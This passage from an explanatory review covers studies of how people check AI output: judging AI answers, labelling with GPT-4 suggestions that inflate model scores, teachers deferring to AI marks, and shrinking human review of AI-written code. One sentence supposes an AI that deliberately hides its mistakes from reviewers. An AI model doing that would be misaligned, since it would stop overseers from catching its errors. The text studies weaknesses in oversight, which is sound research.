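Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who used only web searches, but did not assign them randomly. The ten averaged 73%, about the same as the freelancers who saw the AI's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two answered 43 and 42 of the 48 questions correctly, more than any of the 106 freelancers, while another two got only 24 and 28. The freelancers' scores clustered around 36, the score they would have gotten by copying the AI. Seeing the AI's answers may have helped the people who were worst at researching the questions and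 held back those who were best.

Both experiments used a commit-first design, in which everyone recorded a view before consulting the AI. This may have helped little because most people had no real view to record. A radiologist's provisional reading of an X-ray contains much more information than a guess about Lojban grammar.

### What the best judges did

In the first experiment, the people who caught the AI's mistakes usually asked about the same point in several ways and noticed contradictions, or pieced together the answer from separate facts. Recchia and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 to imitate each participant's approach on 72 new questions. Imitating one person who held particularly long conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. But the gain seems to have come mainly from giving the AI more chances to reconsider, so it is weak evidence of how well the person could judge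 an answer. Looking for contradictions also fails if an AI is consistently wrong or deliberately hides its mistakes.

The two best researchers in the second experiment never saw the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on records of 72 of the two researchers' searches, hoping it would learn their methods, but it did no better than when simply asked the questions.

In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be partly because harder questions led to longer conversations. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. If they are right, the advantage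 over the model alone will shrink as models learn things that only people know now.

### Labels made with an AI's suggestions

Many labels have no single right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community discussions. The main set contained 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some crowdworkers worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model and could accept or ignore them.

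| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

People who saw the suggestions took longer, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people who didn't see the suggestions, so they were probably still reading the excerpts.

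The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the discussions. Without them, the crowdworkers found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when the suggestions were shown as text.

Agreement between people rose because they had all seen the same suggestions. The same could happen if clinicians rating chatbot conversations saw an AI judge's scores first. High agreement would then be weak evidence that their ratings were reliable.

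### How a model's test score rises

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with people's. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × labels in common ÷ (model's labels + people's labels)

In an invented example, people working alone apply the label "mistrust" to 20 excerpts. Model A also applies it to 20, but only ten are the same, so its F1 score is (2 × 10) ÷ (20 + 20), or 0.50. Model B applies it to 20 and matches people on 14, so its score is 0.70.

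Now people label the excerpts again, this time with Model A's suggestions. They keep the ten labels they already shared with Model A, add six of its other ten, and drop four of their own ten that it did not suggest. They end up with 22 labels, 16 of which match Model A's. Model B's matches fall from 14 to 11, because it had three of the four labels they dropped and none of the six they added.

| | Tested against people working alone | Tested against people helped by Model A |
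|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Model A now looks better than Model B, although neither model has changed. A company that used the second set of labels to choose between the models would pick the one that agrees less with independent human judgement.

The rise in the real experiment was similar. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama, another language model, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

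The AI suggestions may have improved the labels. Crowdworkers had twenty categories to keep in mind and may have overlooked some that a model correctly suggested. In that case, the score of 0.79 could be closer to the truth than 0.47. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard that could settle this. Scoring each model against labels made with the other's help would be a useful check. If both scores stayed near 0.79, the suggestions may have helped people notice the same things, but a sharp fall would mean that each model had mostly pulled people towards its own labels.

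Either way, the score no longer measures how well the model matches people who have not seen its answers, which is what developers usually want to know. To measure that, they need to have people label some of the material without suggestions.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested with 1,339 teachers in Greece whether wrong advice misleads people more when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague. The trial with errors planted in ChatGPT's advice had left this question open.

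Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers chose at random whether to say the mark came from a colleague or an AI. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark | Adjusted difference |
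|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh version | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 larger with AI |
| Lenient version | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | 0.11 smaller with AI (not significant) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and personal characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points. This is 22% of the 1.38 points that remained uncorrected when the mark was attributed to a colleague. The paper's headline figure is this 22%, which is not the share of teachers who deferred to the AI. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%.

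The original mark was 5, three points below the correct mark of 8. Teachers corrected roughly 1.6 points of this error when the mark came from a colleague and 1.4 when it came from an AI. Even with a colleague's mark, almost half the error remained, although the teachers only had to count the correct answers. This supports the objection that much of what looks like automation bias is a response to wrong information from any source. But no group marked the exercise without seeing the original mark, so some teachers may have had their own reasons for giving less than 8.

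The result reported in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* applies only to harsh marks, so the title is too broad. For lenient marks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark with an AI to 0.41 points further away, which is too wide to show that the source made no difference.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign that the AI was competent, but the evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, so they may have chosen a rating that justified that mark. On average, they also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions. The AI label had a clearer effect among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

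### Too much reliance and too little

People's attitudes to AI affect which mistakes they make. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI in a task with objectively right answers. Those with a more negative view of AI changed more of its correct labels, while those with a more positive view left more of its wrong labels unchanged. The group with the more negative view was more accurate overall. Fewer than half the participants answered the questions about attitudes, so this pattern may not hold for the rest.

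Participants also rejected fewer of the AI's labels when they had to supply the correct label for each one they rejected. They missed more of the AI's mistakes but changed fewer of its correct labels, and accuracy rose slightly, from 66% to 68%. Requiring this extra work would do more harm in a job where a missed mistake is much worse than an unnecessary correction.

These experiments suggest that people over-rely on an AI when they know little about the subject, when its explanation is plausible enough to pass a partial check, or when correcting it takes extra work. They under-rely on it when they dislike AI, or when something encourages them to look for faults without helping them find the real ones, as the list of questions in the freelancers' experiment seems to have done.

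The balance between the two mistakes also depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, and a warning makes reviewers reject an extra 10% of its wrong answers and an extra 2% of its right ones. If the AI is right 75% of the time, reviewers catch 25 more mistakes and reject 15 more right answers. If it is right 95% of the time, they catch 5 more mistakes and reject 19 more right answers. A general warning can therefore become harmful as an AI improves, unless missing a mistake is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

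### Code review when the volume triples

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared codebase as a pull request, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests.

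By the end, AI wrote about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table applies these percentages to every 100 changes the company made at the start.

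| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, so the falling percentage does not mean that they did less work. But most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment, which people may have given after reading the change carefully or without reading it at all. About nine times as many changes as before went through with no human review.

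Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, controlling for size, and found that AI-written changes were as likely as others to receive a human review. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to approve and merge after the first review. The number of changes is therefore a more likely explanation for the fall in review than excessive trust in AI.

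Public software projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers projects from 224 organisations, found that the share of changes with a human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written code. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect differences between contributors more than whether AI wrote the code.

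Contributors who used automation most had the lowest review rate, below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so AI cannot explain all of the difference. When people review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He et al. found no such difference at their company.

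The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly despite less human review, and developers who adopted AI did not have a larger share of such reversals. They were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because the company should have had to undo more changes if many more serious faults had got through. The automated reviews may have caught many of the faults that people would have found, or people may not have been catching many serious faults in the first place.

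He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and noticing it may take longer when nobody has read the code.
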